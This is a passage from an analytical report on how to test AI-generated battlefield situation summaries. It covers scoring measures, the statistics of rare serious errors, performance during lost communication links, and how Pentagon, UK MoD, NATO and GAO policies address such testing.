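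A replay is limited because the recorded units cannot respond. If the 10:30 summary prompts an officer to call A, the recording contains no answer, and nothing the brigade decides will change what the enemy did. Testers can partly work around this by stopping the recording at 10:30 and asking officers what they would order, but only a live exercise can show the consequences of those orders.

### A measure for each kind of failure

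| What testers score | Measure |
|---|---|
| Claims | Share that the received reports support, and share that match the ground truth |
| Omissions | Share of the vital facts in the received reports that the summary contains |
| Stated ages | Average gap between stated and true observation times, and share of sightings without a time |
| Coverage statements | Share of silent units it names, and share of reporting units it wrongly calls silent |
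| Readers' decisions | Share of wrong statements that officers act on, and share of right ones they reject |

Each claim needs two scores, one for whether it matches the reports and one for whether it matches the situation on the ground, because the software and the reports can fail separately. "Ten enemy tanks" matched what C's scouts sent, but two of the vehicles at the crossroads were recovery vehicles, and a new model would not have corrected the scouts' error.

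Officers should list the vital facts from the reports before they see any summary, or they will tend to list what the summary contains. Automatic similarity measures cannot replace these lists, since Kumar found that scores on one of them moved in the opposite direction to completeness. When a summary gets the age of a report wrong, testers should also record whether it makes the report look newer or older. Looking newer is more dangerous, as when a summary dates C's 09:58 sighting to 10:20 and makes it seem 22 minutes fresher.

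Coverage needs two rates because silence is rare. If one battalion in twelve is silent, software that never reports silence is still right about the other eleven, so its overall accuracy is 92 per cent.

The officers who read the summaries need testing too. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that a model's reliability is not sufficient grounds for acting on its output, partly because of automation bias and partly because people's attention may wane when their job is reduced to watching a display. Testers could therefore give half the officers the software's summary and half a summary that staff wrote from the same reports, then compare their orders. If 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other would act on a false statement, testers would need about 80 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Neither the CAE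 experiment nor the German one was nearly that large. Asking each officer about several different scenes would reduce the number needed.

Buyers seldom get such figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls on the Pentagon to run its own tests instead of relying on vendors' tests or improvised ones, to test systems for particular missions, and to measure how people and AI perform together.

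### Rare errors behind a good average

Suppose two programs each write 100 summaries of 20 statements. Program X gets 40 of its 2,000 statements wrong, all through minor errors such as a misspelt village name. Program Y gets only 10 wrong, but three of those report "no contact" from a battalion that has gone silent. X scores 98 per cent and Y 99.5, so a buyer who compared averages would choose Y, even though its errors could leave a battalion without reinforcements.

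Giving serious errors more weight helps, but enough correct trivial statements can still outweigh one fatal mistake. Counting serious errors separately and setting a limit on them is safer. The testers have to define a serious error before the test, for example as any error or omission that could lead a competent commander to make the wrong decision when lives are at stake. Three people should score each case, because the raters in *Better Together* were unreliable in smaller groups.

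Averaging accuracy across link states hides the errors made during outages. If 90 per cent of summaries come from working links and are 99 per cent accurate, and the rest come from outages and are 70 per cent accurate, the average is about 96 per cent.

### What 300 clean summaries prove

If the software makes a serious error in a share p of its summaries, the chance that n independent summaries contain none is

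(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of summaries contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in a test of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A test of 300 summaries without a serious error therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1 per cent. The usual shortcut for this limit is 3/n, where n is the number of summaries tested. At one summary an hour, a rate of 1 per cent means a serious error about every four days.

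Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 summaries without one, or four months of hourly summaries. If testers find one serious error, they need 473 summaries in total, with no second error, to show that the rate is below 1 per cent.

The 1 per cent limit assumes that the summaries are independent. Thirty summaries from one morning draw on the same reports, so if the software handles that morning well, it probably handles most of the thirty well. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of summaries from each morning and r is the correlation between them. For ten mornings of 30 summaries with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 300 summaries then count as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

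Results from good links also don't carry over to bad ones. If 270 of the 300 clean summaries came from working links and 30 from outages, the error rate during outages could still be almost 10 per cent. The testers need 300 for each link state, or 1,200 for the four states described earlier. They can get these by replaying 300 separate half-hours, preferably from many exercises, under four schedules.

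Scoring is the slow part because, with 20 statements in each summary, the testers would have 24,000 to check. If they limit the triple check to the four most important statements in each summary, such as those about enemy contact and silent units, and spend a minute on each, the work takes three people two weeks.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems (2025)* recommends tying all such evidence to explicit claims about a system. For a brigade, the claim might be "When one battalion is silent, fewer than 1 per cent of summaries contain a serious error." Tests on working links can't support that claim.

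### The Pentagon's strategy and tenets

The Pentagon's current AI strategy, a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), does not require a test of this kind. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told staff to treat rules on testing and evaluation, contracting, and hiring as possible obstacles to fielding. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, so it could waive a replay test required only by department policy.

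The department also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main purchasing criterion. Each new model would restart the count of clean summaries. The department mostly measures progress by speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission. Field results tend to use the same kinds of measures. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that software in the Air Force's 2025 experiments made recommendations 16 times faster than people. A summary program could score very well on speed and usage while reporting "no contact" for silent battalions.

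Under the heading "Responsible AI", Hegseth deals with ideological tuning of models and suppliers' limits on lawful military use. He sets no rule about machine-written summaries, the display of uncertainty or lost communications links. He does order criteria for "robust experimentation" and wants feedback from operators within days, and a replay test could supply both.

Slides by Sablon (2025), from the Pentagon office responsible for critical technologies, describe a center for measuring calibrated trust. The center builds trust with operators during design and testing, and it includes training for them. The slides also call for friendly testers to continuously attack a system throughout its life, and they treat decision and control under DDIL conditions as a separate topic.

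The older rules are six "tenets" of responsible AI from 2021. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, describes them as stressing oversight, verification, "real-time monitoring" and cooperation with allies. Under the 2021 memo, testing should also cover measures of an algorithm's confidence, but the memo has no rule for situation summaries or lost links. Alissa Czyz, who led a review of the tenets for GAO, the congressional watchdog, told NPR that officials understood the tenets to be important, but that the tenets are a memo and not a formal instruction.

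### Britain's directive and NATO's principles

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. In an October 2025 report, the ministry called it its principal policy framework for AI.

JSP 936 comes closest to addressing situation summaries when it warns that credible but wrong output from a language model may mislead people into poor decisions. Any document that AI helped to produce must be labelled as such. With that label, readers of the report on the Chinese ship would have known from the start that a chatbot had a part in it. When AI advises an operator, staff should also identify other sources of information and their provenance.

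The directive covers decision-support tools but exempts common office software, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the output carries little risk. A commander's summary would be very unlikely to qualify, but an officer in a hurry might mistakenly think it did.

Models should provide measures of uncertainty that their various users can understand. This is a recommendation, so a program could omit these measures and still comply.

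JSP 936's general testing rules apply to lost links, though it does not mention them. Developers must define the conditions a system is meant for, which engineers call its operational design domain. They must show that it works throughout those conditions, including at the edges, and behaves safely when inputs fall outside them. If the domain includes outages, the software must meet its targets during them. If not, developers must still show that it fails safely, perhaps by printing the last reports with their times and writing no prose. After a model update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. Users must monitor the system's performance and surroundings, so a brigade would have to notice when C's silence had taken the software outside its tested conditions.

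The ministry describes the directive as an aiming point because many of the tools and frameworks behind it are unfinished. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military flying, says that differences between AI and ordinary software may create safety risks that are hard to quantify. It sees no general solution yet that doesn't rely on protections designed into the surrounding system. One such protection for summaries is a coverage line that ordinary code fills in.

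According to the law firm Burges Salmon, newer ministry guidance for suppliers treats assurance as a repeating process and calls for evidence about the whole system as well as the model. This approach suits situation summaries, because a good model can write a bad summary from an incomplete database.

NATO has six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its revised strategy adds that test facilities can check AI under varied technological, procedural and operational conditions. These could include degraded communications, but the strategy does not require testing under them. Explainability and traceability is the principle most relevant to summaries. Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* quotes this principle, which calls for AI applications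 to be understandable and transparent, "including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". NATO set up a review board to turn the principles into practical guidance.

| Rules | Situation summaries | Uncertainty | Lost links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon strategy (2026) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pentagon tenets (2021) | Nothing | Confidence measures in testing | Nothing |
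| JSP 936 (2024) | Must label AI products; warning about credible errors | Should show measures of it | Not named, but testing rules apply |
| NATO principles | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

### What the Government Accountability Office found

On 14 October 2026 GAO published its review of how the Pentagon applies the tenets. It surveyed ten officials about ten of more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, the projects' uses include identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

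Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. That may be a good sign, because teams that look for risks are more likely to find them. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anybody would monitor their project continuously once it was in use, the most worrying answer for software whose accuracy depends on links that change from hour to hour.

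The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share from 7 to 65 per cent. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most of the components surveyed had at least begun to set up oversight and apply the tenets. Some projects were also at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not exist yet.

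GAO also examined the staff and plans behind the tenets. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing gap. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

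### Contested operations and the cost of delay

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Daniels (2026) says US forces should presume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or nonexistent. Daniels recommends making clear who has authority over an AI system at each stage of its life, and passing soldiers' experience back to industry faster. Daniels also recommends that testers try systems against battlefield conditions that were not in their training, and that military schools teach people to use AI "with earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt".

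Applied to summaries, this would mean testing them under outage conditions by default and with a good link only as a special case. But the phrase about reflexive doubt covers only people who rely on AI too little, and experiments have also found many who rely on it too much. Daniels draws lessons on earning users' trust from Tesla, whose Autopilot Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita had studied as a case of automation bias.

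The defence contractor Leidos and three smaller companies, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case, funded the report. The Atlantic Council says that it keeps control of the content and that Daniels alone is responsible for the conclusions, but some of the funders could gain if the Pentagon bought more AI for units with poor connections. Daniels was also the outside commentator in the Military Times article on the GAO review, so the report and the article are not independent sources of support for more testing.

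Slow testing also has a drawback, because a force that waits keeps using what it already has. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* attributes the slow adoption of many military AI tools partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that the barriers to adoption are significant in peacetime and even in a limited war. It also finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of US air strikes in Iran without bringing strategic success, so getting a faster tool sooner does not always bring much benefit.

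The argument for fielding software quickly is strongest when the existing method is error-prone. Suppose that staff officers make a serious error in 5 per cent of the summaries they write by hand, and that software makes one in 1 per cent. With a summary every hour, staff would make about 36 serious errors a month and the software about 7. Delaying the software for four months to prove a rate of 0.1 per cent would cause more than a hundred avoidable errors. JSP 936 allows for this reasoning, since developers may be able to argue that the AI adds no more risk than the people or system it replaces.

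However, nobody has published the 5 per cent figure. To find it, testers would have to give staff officers the same recorded reports and score all the summaries in the same way, without knowing whether an officer or the software wrote each one. The result could vary with the state of the links. If officers make serious errors in 3 per cent of summaries during an outage and the software in 10 per cent, the case for speed holds only while the links work.

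The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends quick, repeated testing to keep up with the technology (CNAS, 2025). A headquarters could use the software on working links as soon as it passes the test for them, while officers write outage summaries by hand until it also passes the outage test. When a new model arrives, testers can rerun the same recordings, and two weeks of scoring fits within the Pentagon's 30 days. A vendor that has seen the recordings can tune its model to them, so testers should keep some secret and add a new exercise each time.
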